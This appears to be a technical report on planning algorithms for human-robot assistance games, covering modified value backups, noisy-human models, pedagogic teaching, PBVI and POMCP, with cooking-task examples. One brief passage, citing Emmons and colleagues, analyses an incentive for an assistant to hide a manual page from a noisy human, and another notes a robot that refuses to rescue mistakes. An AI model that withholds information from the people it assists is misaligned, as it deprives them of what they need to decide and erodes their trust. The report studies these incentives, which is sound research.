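The robot needs its belief only for the last step. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent can follow such a plan to the end by reacting to its observations, without updating a belief. In the kitchen, a robot with the first plan only has to remember to cook soup after tomato and a sandwich after bread.

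The algorithm searches for a robot plan, but the same calculations also give the human's policy. At each step, the human takes the action with the highest $Q_\sigma$ for the true goal. If two actions tie, the human can take either, because the plan specifies the robot's response to each.

### Why this finds the joint optimum

Malik and colleagues prove in a few sentences that the algorithm is optimal. Because the human knows the goal and the robot's plan, the maximum always selects the human's best action, so the update never discards it. A fuller proof has to show that choosing an action for each goal separately is as good as choosing a whole decision rule, and that deleting plans in step 7 preserves optimality.

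Each entry $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ of a value vector is the highest total reward that a human with goal $\theta$ can earn from state $s$ onwards when the robot follows plan $\sigma$. The proof is by induction. At the last decision, the entry is the highest reward the human can earn given the robot's action. If the claim holds at time $t + 1$, then $Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)$ is the value of taking $a^H$ at time $t$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, so its maximum over $a^H$ is the highest total from time $t$.

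Next, fix a robot plan $\sigma$, a world state $s$ and a belief $b$. The coordinator wants the decision rule with the highest average value, which is

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, Q_\sigma(s, \delta(\theta); \theta) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{a^H} Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta).$$

The two sides are equal because each term of the sum on the left contains only one entry of the table $\delta$, and the probabilities $b(\theta)$ are never negative. Changing the human's action for soup, for example, doesn't affect the term for a sandwich, so the coordinator can fill in the table one goal at a time. The right-hand side is the value of the modified vector at belief $b$.

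In the kitchen, the first robot plan gives the human 4.5 or 1 when the goal is soup, and 5 or 0 when it is a sandwich. The four decision rules therefore give the vectors $(4.5, 5)$, $(4.5, 0)$, $(1, 5)$ and $(1, 0)$. The first vector is at least as high as the others in both entries, so its decision rule is the best response whatever the robot believes.

The equation holds for every robot plan, so the best plan under the modified update has the same value as the best combination of a robot plan and a human policy.

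This argument would fail if the solver used the coordinator's value equation directly. In that equation, the robot's reply depends on its new belief, which depends on the whole decision rule, so changing the human's action for one goal can affect a human with another goal. Fixing the robot's plan removes this interaction, because the reply to a tomato is then the same whatever the tomato reveals. The solver accounts for that information later, when it compares the plans.

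The robot's choice of plan has to stay outside the sum over goals, because the robot doesn't know the goal. Picking the best plan for each goal separately would give $0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.4 \cdot 5 = 5$ in the kitchen example, but to achieve that value the robot would have to know the goal already, since it would need to respond to bread with soup for one goal and a sandwich for the other.

Peralez and colleagues use the same exchange in their proof for chains of command, once for each player.

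### Deleting plans

In an ordinary POMDP, an algorithm can safely delete a plan that is not best at any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that wherever a longer plan might continue with the deleted plan, some remaining plan would do at least as well.

A human who responds to the robot complicates this slightly, because replacing a continuation can change what the human does. Suppose a robot plan continues after tomato with a plan that the solver wants to delete. The human's best decision rule against the original plan determines the belief after tomato, and some remaining plan is at least as good at that belief. If the robot switches to that plan and the human keeps the same rule, the pair does at least as well as before. The human may now have a better response, but that can only raise the value, so the deletion is safe here too.

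To test whether a vector $\alpha$ is worth keeping, a solver can look for the belief at which it has the largest lead over all the others:

$$\max_{b,\, \varepsilon}\; \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_x b(x)\,\big[\alpha(x) - \alpha'(x)\big] \ge \varepsilon \;\text{ for every other vector } \alpha'.$$

This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The solver keeps the vector if the lead $\varepsilon$ is positive. For the plan of always cooking soup, the largest possible lead is 0, which occurs when soup is certain and the plan ties with $(5, 4)$.

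Two vectors can also together make a third useless when neither does so alone. A plan with the vector $(4.6, 4.4)$ beats $(4.5, 5)$ if soup is certain and $(5, 4)$ if a sandwich is certain, but at every belief at least one of those two vectors is better.

The simplest solver generates every candidate plan before testing any. In *Incremental Pruning*, Cassandra and Littman (2013; first published in 1997) study a faster approach that deletes plans while still building them. They found it to be the most efficient exact method for POMDPs at the time, and it solved problems that an earlier algorithm could not finish in a reasonable time.

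The same shortcut works with the modified update. For a given robot action, the solver can process the replies to one human action at a time. In the kitchen, replying to bread with soup or a sandwich gives the vectors $(5, 1)$ and $(1, 5)$, while the same replies to tomato give $(4.5, 0)$ and $(0.5, 4)$. Pairing each reply to bread with each reply to tomato, and taking the higher number in each position, produces the four vectors in the table above.

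With more than two human actions, the solver can add the actions one at a time and, after each round, delete any partial vector that is not best at any belief. Such a vector could not have led to a better plan after another human action was added. For goals where the new action is better, its value replaces the partial vector's, and the competitors end up at least as high. For any belief, some competitor also does at least as well on average over the remaining goals, weighted by that belief.

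### A two-step plan in the cooking task

Malik and colleagues tested the update on the cooking task introduced earlier, where the human and the robot prepare a recipe together. The state of the kitchen is the amount of each ingredient so far. The players earn 1 if they make the recipe the human wants and 0 otherwise, and the robot initially considers all recipes equally likely.

Suppose there are two recipes and two steps. A sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. Suppose also that the robot prepares meat first and bread second, whatever the human does. The table shows the highest total the human can earn after each first action.

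| Human's first action | Kitchen after the first step | Best total if the goal is soup | Best total if the goal is a sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 meat, 1 bread | 0 | 1, by doing nothing next |
| Tomato | 1 meat, 1 tomato | 1, by adding another tomato | 0 |
| Meat | 2 meat | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 meat | 0 | 1, by adding bread next |

The highest number in each of the last two columns is 1, so without discounting the plan has the value vector $(1, 1)$, the best possible at any belief. The robot doesn't have to learn anything in this case, because the human can adapt to its plan and complete either recipe.

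Malik and colleagues report another optimal pair of policies for these recipes. The robot again starts with meat. The human prepares tomatoes if the goal is soup and waits if it is a sandwich. They call the waiting pure signaling because someone working alone would have no reason to pause, whereas here preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot. Both pairs always produce the right meal, so the choice between them depends on how the solver breaks ties.

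A human and robot can do much worse together if the human doesn't adapt to the robot. In tests with three ingredients, Malik and colleagues compared the optimal pair with a pair in which the human planned as if working alone and the robot expected this. The optimal pair always made the right recipe, while the other pair failed up to half the time.

### How much time the update saves

The modified update reduces the number of actions from $|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$ to $|A^R|$. With ten goals and ten actions for each player, this is a reduction from $10^{11}$ to 10. Malik and colleagues state the result as their Theorem 2: the update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of order

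$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}.$$

The solver has to compare all the human's actions for every entry of a vector. This takes no longer than adding up the values of all the observations, which a general POMDP solver already does for each entry.

The factor applies to a single step with the same set of continuations, and the savings multiply over several steps. In the cooking task with two ingredients, the modified method forms $3^4 = 81$ two-step plans before it deletes any, however many recipes there are, while the standard method forms 43 million with three recipes.

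The table sets the modified update's times, which Malik and colleagues measured in 2018 with two ingredients, beside those of the standard update.

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.448 seconds | 0.071 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.111 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.158 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.219 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.307 seconds |

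The modified update was about 63 times as fast with two recipes and about 3,500 times as fast with three. Going from two recipes to six made it take only about four times as long.

With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. A modern computer would run both methods faster, but the standard one would still run into the same exponential growth after a few more recipes.

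Incremental pruning speeds up the deletion of plans by avoiding many useless combinations of continuations, but a solver that uses it on the coordinator's POMDP still has to go through every decision rule. Letting the human best-respond inside the backup addresses this separate part of the problem, so a solver can use both improvements.

Malik and colleagues mention another compatible improvement. Because the robot can see the world state, a solver can keep a separate set of vectors for each world state, with one entry per goal. A solver that doesn't do this may keep plans that are useful only at beliefs the robot can never have.

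They also compare their method with algorithms for general Dec-POMDPs that discard some of the other players' unreasonable strategies. Those algorithms can't guarantee an exponential saving, because in general no player knows enough to calculate a best response for each hidden state.

### The robot's plans still multiply

The number of goals has disappeared from the count of actions, but the number of human actions still appears as an exponent. At each step, the solver has to generate

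$$|A^R| \cdot |\Gamma_{t+1}|^{|A^H|}$$

robot plans, where $|\Gamma_{t+1}|$ is the number of continuations it has kept. The table shows how quickly this grows in the cooking task if the solver never deletes a plan.

| Steps | Two ingredients (3 actions each) | Three ingredients (4 actions each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 81 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 1.6 million | $4.4 \times 10^{12}$ |

Deletion makes the real numbers much smaller, but the pattern fits the experiments by Malik and colleagues, in which both methods slowed down much more with extra ingredients than with extra recipes. Extra recipes still make the vectors longer, and they can leave the solver with more plans to keep, since there are more beliefs at which a plan could be best.

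The exponent remains even if the solver only computes the best plan for a single belief. In an ordinary POMDP, the solver picks the best continuation after each observation separately for each action, which takes about $|A| \cdot |Z| \cdot |\Gamma_{t+1}|$ comparisons. It can't choose the continuations separately when the human responds to the plan, because the best continuation after one human action depends on the continuations after the others.

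The solver has to compare complete sets of replies because the robot's best reply to one human action can depend on its reply to another. In the kitchen example, if the robot replies to tomato with soup, it should reply to bread with a sandwich, which gives 4.7 instead of 3.4. If it replies to tomato with a sandwich, it should reply to bread with soup, which gives 4.6 instead of 2.6.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the same idea for games with a single exchange, pairing each robot policy with the human's best response. Their hardness proof also covers this smaller search, so letting the human best-respond doesn't make these games easy in general.

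Solvers for larger games therefore have to give up on comparing every plan, which is what point-based and tree-search planners do.

### A human who doesn't know everything

Xie and colleagues extend the modified backup to a better-informed agent who still doesn't know the full state of the world. The only change to the argument is that this agent chooses a best action for each belief they might hold, because they can't choose one for each hidden state. The solver fixes the other agent's action and then finds the better-informed agent's best response at each of those beliefs.

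Their backup takes polynomial time because it stores the value of one current joint policy and looks for local improvements, rather than comparing all possible continuations. They built it into a search algorithm and compared it with two versions that store more general value functions. One tries all the decision rules, and the other searches them with integer programming.

The version with the fast backup performed best on all the test problems. On a small communication problem, it was 5 times as fast as the version that tries all the rules and 200 times as fast as the one that uses integer programming. On the tiger problem, it completed about 652 search passes per second, compared with 0.55 and 0.005 for the other two, respectively.

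Each of its passes makes less progress, because an update at one belief doesn't carry over to similar beliefs. On a recycling-robot problem, it needed 83 passes, while the others needed 50. It can save memory by keeping only the most recent part of the less-informed agent's history, but this can make its results unreliable. With some short histories on the tiger problem, its lower bound on the best value was above its upper bound.

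## Planning for a human who is not perfectly rational

The modified backup assumes that the human always takes the best action for their goal. Real people make mistakes, and a robot that plans as if they didn't may misread them. Malik and colleagues therefore extended their backup to humans who only tend to choose good actions.

### From a maximum to an average

The solver still starts with a robot plan $\sigma$ and computes the value $Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)$ of each human action. Instead of keeping only the highest value, it weights every value by the probability that the human takes that action:

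$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H\big(a^H \mid Q_\sigma(s, \cdot\,; \theta)\big)\; Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta).$$

Here $\pi^H$ can be any rule that turns action values into probabilities. The most common choice is the Boltzmann-rational human, for whom

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid Q_\sigma) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q_\sigma(s, a^H; \theta)\big).$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ controls how reliably the human picks good actions. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the human approaches perfect rationality. With $\beta = 1$, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

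Fern and colleagues used the same formula with the action values of a person working alone. Here the action values include the robot's responses, so the human still adapts to the robot's plan and may teach the robot, though imperfectly.

The solver can still work backwards from the end of the game. The action values at time $t$ depend only on the robot's plan and on the vectors for time $t+1$, which already account for the human's later mistakes. They don't depend on the robot's belief, so each entry of a plan's vector is a fixed number, and the plan's value is still the average of the entries weighted by the belief. The time and memory needed are the same as for a rational human.

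In a game without a last step, a solver repeats the backup until the values stop changing. If the backup takes a maximum and the discount factor is below 1, the solver always reaches the same values wherever it starts, because taking a maximum can't widen the largest gap between two sets of values. The Boltzmann average can widen that gap, so the final values may depend on the starting ones. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single agent, two actions and a discount factor of 0.98. For some values of $\beta$, the backup leaves two different sets of values unchanged. They propose a different average, mellowmax, that avoids this problem.

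### One backup in the kitchen

Suppose that $\beta = 1$ in the soup-or-sandwich game, and that the robot plans to reply to bread with a sandwich and to tomato with soup. For a human who wants soup, tomato is then worth 4.5 and bread 1, so the probability of tomato is

$$\frac{e^{4.5}}{e^{4.5} + e^{1}} \approx 0.971,$$

so the first entry of the value vector is $0.971 \cdot 4.5 + 0.029 \cdot 1 \approx 4.40$. A human who wants a sandwich prepares bread with probability 0.993, which makes the second entry 4.97. The other plans work the same way.

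| Reply to bread | Reply to tomato | Vector for a rational human | Vector for $\beta = 1$ | Value at the prior for $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | Soup | (4.5, 5) | (4.40, 4.97) | 4.63 |
| Soup | Sandwich | (5, 4) | (4.95, 3.86) | 4.51 |
| Soup | Soup | (5, 1) | (4.81, 0.73) | 3.18 |
| Sandwich | Sandwich | (1, 5) | (0.81, 4.73) | 2.38 |

The first plan is still the best, and the human's mistakes lower its value by less than 0.1. The human rarely makes mistakes under this plan because they would lose a lot of reward by doing so.

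The robot can no longer be certain of the goal. Under the first plan, the probability of soup is 0.995 after tomato and 0.04 after bread. But every action is now possible under every goal, so Bayes' rule always gives the robot a belief, even after a surprising action.

When $\beta$ is below about 0.1, the human is so erratic that the robot does best to ignore the ingredient and always cook soup. At $\beta = 0$ the human chooses uniformly at random, and always cooking soup is worth 3.05, while each of the two signaling plans is worth 2.65.

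### What "optimal" means now

The algorithm finds the joint optimum when the human is rational, but with a noisy human it finds only the robot's best policy given the model of how the human behaves. The pair could do better if the human made no mistakes.

This kind of optimality can have odd results, because a more helpful response to a mistake can lower the average total. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, the goal is known, and the human chooses between a good action worth 4 in total and a bad one. If the robot does nothing after the bad action, that action is worth 0, the human takes it 1.8% of the time, and the average total is 3.93. If the robot helps after the bad action, making it worth 1, the human takes it 4.7% of the time and the average falls to 3.86. In general, a small increase in an action's value lowers the average if that action is worse than the average by more than $1/\beta$.

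This also affects the algorithm, which deletes continuations that are not best at any belief. It would delete the option of doing nothing, and with it the best plan. Malik and colleagues prove optimality only for the rational human, whose response to a better continuation can never lower the value. For a noisy human, the version with deletion can miss the best plan.

*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) shows the same effect in competitive games. When a player commits to a strategy and a noisy opponent responds to it, the player's best strategy may include an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does. The paper also proves that finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with several moves, even if they are zero-sum.

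A designer may not want a robot that refuses to rescue people from their mistakes. The refusal helps only if the person knows about it in advance, and once the mistake has happened, refusing just loses reward.

Emmons and colleagues describe a related incentive to withhold information from a Boltzmann-rational human. In their example, an assistant can show someone a short summary of a software command or its manual page. Both contain enough information for the person to choose correctly, but the person is more likely to misinterpret the manual page. The assistant's best policy can be to hide the manual page, even if neither player has private information.

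### Solving for the human's policy and the robot's belief together

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier method that keeps the robot's belief in the calculation. The method draws on research into how people teach. It assumes a pedagogic human, who considers what the robot will learn from their actions, and a pragmatic robot, which takes this into account when it interprets those actions.

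The human sees the robot's action before choosing their own. The value of a pair of actions, $Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, depends on the robot's belief $b$, and two equations describe what happens next:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big),$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

These equations are circular. The new belief $b'$ depends on the human's policy, which depends on the action values. Those values depend on $b'$, because the robot's next move depends on what it has learned. The solver therefore has to find a fixed point, which is a policy and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

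The algorithm works backwards in time over a grid of beliefs:

1. For each world state, belief on the grid and robot action, find a human policy and a belief update that are consistent, given the values already computed for the next time step.
2. Calculate the value of each human action for every goal.
3. For each world state and belief, choose the robot action with the highest expected value.

Malik and colleagues avoid the circularity by fixing the robot's whole plan first.

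There may be several fixed points. In the kitchen with $\beta = 1$, each of the first three plans in the table corresponds to one. In the third, the robot always cooks soup and the human chooses mainly by the ingredient's own reward. The probability of soup is then 0.56 after bread and 0.68 after tomato, so cooking soup is the robot's best reply to both. This fixed point is worth 3.18, compared with 4.63 for the best one. A solver that compares value vectors would choose the better plan, but one that accepts any consistent pair might not.

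Fisac and colleagues recognize this problem. They suggest that people tend to settle on the most obvious code, and they leave how a robot should do the same for future research.

The approach was tested in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Both the human and the robot can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the human wants soup and the robot initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the human waits. The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A robot that expects the human to act as if the robot already knew the goal sees the same actions and fails to make the soup.

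They also calculated the chance of making the right meal with four possible recipes, this time with a modified form of POMDP value iteration.

| Human's rationality | Human ignores the robot's learning | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching makes little difference when the human is very noisy. But at $\beta = 5$, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair succeeds more often than a pair whose human is perfectly rational but ignores what the robot needs to learn. In all these calculations, the robot has the correct model of the human.

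With steps of 0.1, the method's belief grid grows from 11 points for two goals to 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Malik and colleagues point out that the grid method does not guarantee an optimal solution and covers only Boltzmann-rational humans. The method also assumes that people can work out the robot's belief, and treats any errors they make in doing so as part of the noise.

### When the robot has the wrong model

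Malik and colleagues used their cooking task, with three ingredients and four recipes, to test what happens when the robot plans for one kind of human but works with another. The simulated human either followed the game's solution or acted as if working alone, and was either rational or Boltzmann-rational. The table shows how often the pair made the right recipe.

| Actual human | Robot expects: game solution, rational | Game solution, noisy | Ignores robot, rational | Ignores robot, noisy | Average |
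|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game solution, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 94% |
| Game solution, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Ignores robot, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Ignores robot, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% | 41% |

The human's behavior mattered much more than the robot's model of the human. When the human followed the game solution, the pair usually succeeded, even if the robot expected a human who ignored it. The success rate never exceeded 74% when the human did ignore the robot, whichever model the robot used.

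Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. For example, the correct model did slightly worse than one of the wrong ones when the human was rational but ignored the robot, even though a true best response can't have a lower expected value than another policy.

A larger experiment used 20 kinds of human behavior. The human was perfectly rational, was Boltzmann-rational with $\beta$ equal to 1 or 5, or took a random action 1% or 10% of the time and the best action otherwise. Each of these five types came with and without a bias towards waiting, created by adding a reward of 0.25 for every wait. Each of the resulting ten policies had one version that followed the game solution and one that ignored the robot. As before, pairs did much better when the human taught the robot, and the human's other flaws then did less harm.

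These tests are encouraging for people who teach as the game solution predicts, but they don't show whether real people do.

### Should a robot expect people to teach it?

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 12 people, which they call very preliminary. Each participant cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that didn't, and knew which was which. The robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes, but the two robots did about equally well with two, three or four. Ten participants preferred the robot that expected teaching. Many said they had acted the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

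Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They call a human literal if they simply pursue the goal, and a robot literal if it expects this. The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, and the pedagogic robot expects a pedagogic human. They prove that, in any game with a shared reward, the four pairs have this order from best to worst, with ties possible:

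1. pedagogic human and pedagogic robot;
2. pedagogic human and literal robot;
3. literal human and literal robot;
4. literal human and pedagogic robot.

The proof has three steps. A pedagogic human with a pedagogic robot does at least as well as a pedagogic human with a literal robot, because the pedagogic robot is a best response to the pedagogic human. That second pair does at least as well as a literal human with a literal robot, because the pedagogic human improves on the literal one when working with a literal robot. The literal pair does at least as well as a literal human with a pedagogic robot, because the literal robot is a best response to the literal human. A robot that wrongly expects the human to teach therefore does no better than one that overlooks the human's teaching. The results for noisy humans in Malik and colleagues' experiment fit this order, with success rates of 97%,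 75%, 48% and 41%.

Milli and Dragan then used recorded data from 60 people who moved through a grid with tiles of three colors, where each color was either safe or lost them points. Some participants were only trying to score points. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the points the learner scored. The robots had to infer which colors were safe. The literal robot did better with people who were not teaching. It did slightly better even with people who were teaching, but that difference was not statistically significant.

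One reason may be that people differ. The pedagogic model described people better than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture can't fully explain the result with real people.

Milli and Dragan show that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about their goals. The model can predict most actions well and still misestimate how strongly the important ones favor one goal over another.

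Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a pragmatic robot reacts more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome even if the robot's model is inaccurate. They support this with theory and a simulated block-building task, but they did not test it on people.

The assumption that people choose actions according to their value can also fail. Laidlaw and colleagues trained Minecraft assistants with eight different human models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with reward-maximizing models did worst, including one trained with an approximately Boltzmann-rational model. These simulated humans were far too efficient. Working alone, they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real players. The best assistants were trained with models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

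In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the simulated human was still learning which options were best. A robot that ignored this learning usually did worse than the human acting alone. Modeling the learning generally helped, even when the model was wrong, but some mismatches between the model and how the human learned still made the assistance fail.

If the designer has the right kind of model but doesn't know $\beta$, it may be safer to guess low. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four values of $\beta$ for inferring rewards from demonstrations, and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality seemed better than overestimating it. A robot that assumes too high a $\beta$ treats mistakes as strong evidence about the goal. A planner could also make $\beta$ part of the hidden state and infer it along with the goal, but its value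 vectors would be longer.

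## Point-based and sampling planners, and how far they scale

Exact solvers only work for small games because they plan for every possible belief and compare every combination of continuations. Point-based planners save time by computing values only at selected beliefs, and sampling planners do so by simulating a limited number of possible futures. Malik and colleagues adapted a planner of each type to assistance games.

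### Point-based value iteration

Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011), in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, describe point-based value iteration, or PBVI. The solver keeps a finite set $B$ of beliefs and at most one value vector for each of them. In an ordinary POMDP it works as follows:

1. Start with the initial belief and a value vector so low that no policy could do worse.
2. Back up the value at each belief in $B$. For each action and each observation, pick the stored vector that is best at this belief. Combine these choices with the reward to get one new vector per action, and keep the best one.
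3. Repeat the backup once for each step of the game.
4. Add more beliefs to $B$ and go back to step 2, until time runs out or the values are good enough.

These separate choices make step 2 fast. With 10 actions, 10 observations and 100 stored vectors, PBVI makes about 10,000 comparisons for each belief, while an exact backup forms $10^{21}$ candidate plans before deleting any.

For example, the human in the soup-or-sandwich game may toss a coin when the goal is soup and always prepare bread when the goal is a sandwich. After tomato, soup is the best reply. After bread, a sandwich is better, since it is worth $0.4 \cdot 4 = 1.6$ and soup is worth $0.3 \cdot 4 = 1.2$. The solver can make these two choices separately and still find the best response, which is worth 3.65.

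Pineau and colleagues found that choosing beliefs at random works reasonably well with fewer than 20 states but poorly with 100 or more. Simulating the game and using beliefs that the agent could reach works better. In Malik and colleagues' version, the solver simulates one step for each robot action from every belief in $B$, then adds the new belief that is farthest from the existing ones.

### The error bound

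Let $\delta_B$ be the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in $B$, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Pineau and colleagues prove that the error after any number of backups is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\, \delta_B}{(1 - \gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step.

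The proof starts with a single backup. Let $b'$ be the belief with the largest error and $b$ the nearest belief in $B$. The solver has a vector $\alpha$ that is best at $b$, but it may be missing the vector $\alpha'$ that is best at $b'$. Since $\alpha$ is at least as good as $\alpha'$ at $b$, the error at $b'$ is at most

$$(\alpha' - \alpha) \cdot (b' - b) \le \frac{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}{1 - \gamma}\, \delta_B.$$

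Each further backup multiplies the earlier error by at most $\gamma$ and adds at most this much new error. Summing the geometric series gives the second factor of $1 - \gamma$ in the denominator.

The bound is often too loose to be a useful guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and $\delta_B = 0.1$, it allows an error of 40, although the total reward can't exceed 20. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) notes that practical solvers don't space their belief points evenly, even though the bound depends on the spacing.

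The bound also holds if $\delta_B$ covers only the beliefs the agent can reach. This helps in assistance games with a rational human, where the robot can reach only a limited number of beliefs. With six recipes, for example, it can reach 63 per world state. If $B$ contains all the reachable beliefs, $\delta_B$ is zero, and PBVI finds the optimal value as long as each backup finds the best vector at its belief.

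### The human's choice links the continuations

When the human responds to the robot's plan, finding that vector means choosing all the continuations together, as explained earlier. For a given robot action $a^R$, the solver needs to find

$$\max_{v} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{a^H} \Big[ R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s', \theta) \Big],$$

where $v$ assigns a stored continuation to each human action. In the kitchen, this joint choice gives 4.7, with a sandwich after bread and soup after tomato. If the robot has to continue in the same way after both ingredients, the best it can do is always cook soup, for a value of 3.4.

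Malik and colleagues' formula for the adapted PBVI backup doesn't make this joint choice. With $x = (s, \theta)$ for the hidden state, it is

$$V(b) = \max_{a^R} \Big[ \sum_x b(x) R(x) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \max_{\alpha \in \Gamma_{t+1}} \sum_x b(x) \sum_{x'} P(x', a^H \mid x, a^R, \alpha)\, \alpha(x') \Big].$$

The maximum over continuations is inside the sum over human actions, as in an ordinary POMDP. But the probability of each human action depends on only one continuation, $\alpha$, as if the robot would continue with $\alpha$ whatever the human did.

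The following check of the formula and the pseudocode is original to this report. In the kitchen, if the robot will cook the same meal either way, the human always prefers bread because bread itself has the higher reward. The term for tomato is therefore zero under either continuation. The term for bread is 3.4 with soup as the continuation and 2.6 with a sandwich, so the formula gives 3.4.

In other games, the formula can give a value that is too high. Suppose a human puts a cup on the left or the right of a table, and the robot then reaches to one side and earns 1 if it gets the cup. Whichever side the robot will reach to, the human puts the cup there, so the terms for "left" and "right" are both 1. The formula adds them to get 2, but the players can never earn more than 1.

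The pseudocode avoids this double counting, but it has the first problem. It loops over robot actions and single stored vectors, which produces $|A^R| \cdot |\Gamma_{t+1}|$ candidates. One line refers to a separate continuation $v(a^H)$ for each human action, but the loop never chooses one. If the solver uses the loop's single vector after every human action, the kitchen again has a value of 3.4. The code behind the experiments may differ from the printed version.

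The shared continuation does no harm in some games. In the two-recipe cooking task described earlier, for example, whatever the human does, the robot can prepare meat and then bread, and the human can still complete either recipe.

The same check affects the error bound, which Malik and colleagues adapt from Pineau and colleagues and state as Theorem 3. By treating the continuation as part of the hidden state, they prove that each backup shrinks errors, and they take the rest from the original proof. But that proof assumes that the solver finds the best vector at each belief in $B$. With a shared continuation, the value in the kitchen stays at 3.4 even if $B$ contains every belief, so the bound can't hold. It does hold for a rational human if the solver chooses the continuations jointly.

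### A one-exchange game inside each backup

The joint choice at a single belief $b$ is an assistance game with one exchange. A goal is drawn from $b$, the human chooses an action, and the robot replies with a stored continuation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' hardness result applies to games of this form, so there is probably no fast backup that always finds the best combination.

As in other one-exchange games, the solver can try every combination of stored vectors, one per human action, if there are few human actions, or every decision rule if there are few goals. With 100 stored vectors and four human actions, there are $10^8$ combinations for each robot action and belief. If the solver could choose the vector for each human action separately, it would need only 400 comparisons. Trying every decision rule is the standard PBVI backup for the coordinator's POMDP.

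For larger problems, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe a structure that a solver could use. They represent a robot policy as a set of pairs, each made up of a human action and the robot's reply. The value of a set is the expected reward when the human picks the best pair for their goal. If rewards are never negative, adding a pair can't lower this value, and it helps less the more pairs the set already has. These diminishing returns are called submodularity. In the kitchen, the pair "sandwich after tomato" is worth 1.9 by itself but adds only 1.2 to a set that already contains "soup after bread".

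A simple greedy method starts with the most valuable pair, then adds the pair that most improves the set, allowing one reply for each human action. In the kitchen, it starts with "soup after bread", worth 3.4, then adds "sandwich after tomato", which raises the total to 4.6. It misses the best plan, worth 4.7, because that plan doesn't contain the most valuable single pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that guarantees about 63% of the best value.

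A PBVI solver could use such a method inside its backup, but the guarantee would weaken with each step. Over five steps, it would fall to $0.63^5$, about 10% of the best value, although typical results could be much better.

### Searching a tree of histories

PBVI's vectors need an entry for every hidden state, which is impractical when there are billions of them. In 2010, Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, introduced POMCP, a planner that only needs a simulator of the problem. It builds a search tree in which each node is a history of actions and observations. Before each real action, it repeats these steps:

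1. Draw a hidden state at random from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree. At each history $h$, simulate the action $a$ with the highest score
$$V(ha) + c \sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(ha)}}$$
and follow the branch for the observation that results.
3. On reaching a history that isn't in the tree yet, add it and play out the rest of the game with random actions.
4. Update the average reward of every history along the path.

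In the score, $V(ha)$ is the average reward so far after taking action $a$, the $N$ values count visits, and the constant $c$ controls how much the planner explores. Suppose $c = 1$ and the planner has visited a history 100 times. It has tried one action 80 times, with an average of 0.6, and a second action 20 times, with an average of 0.5. Their scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so it tries the second action next.

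When time is up, the planner takes the action with the highest average return. After the real observation, it keeps only the matching branch of the tree. The hidden states that reached this branch in simulations serve as samples from the new belief, so the planner never calculates the belief exactly.

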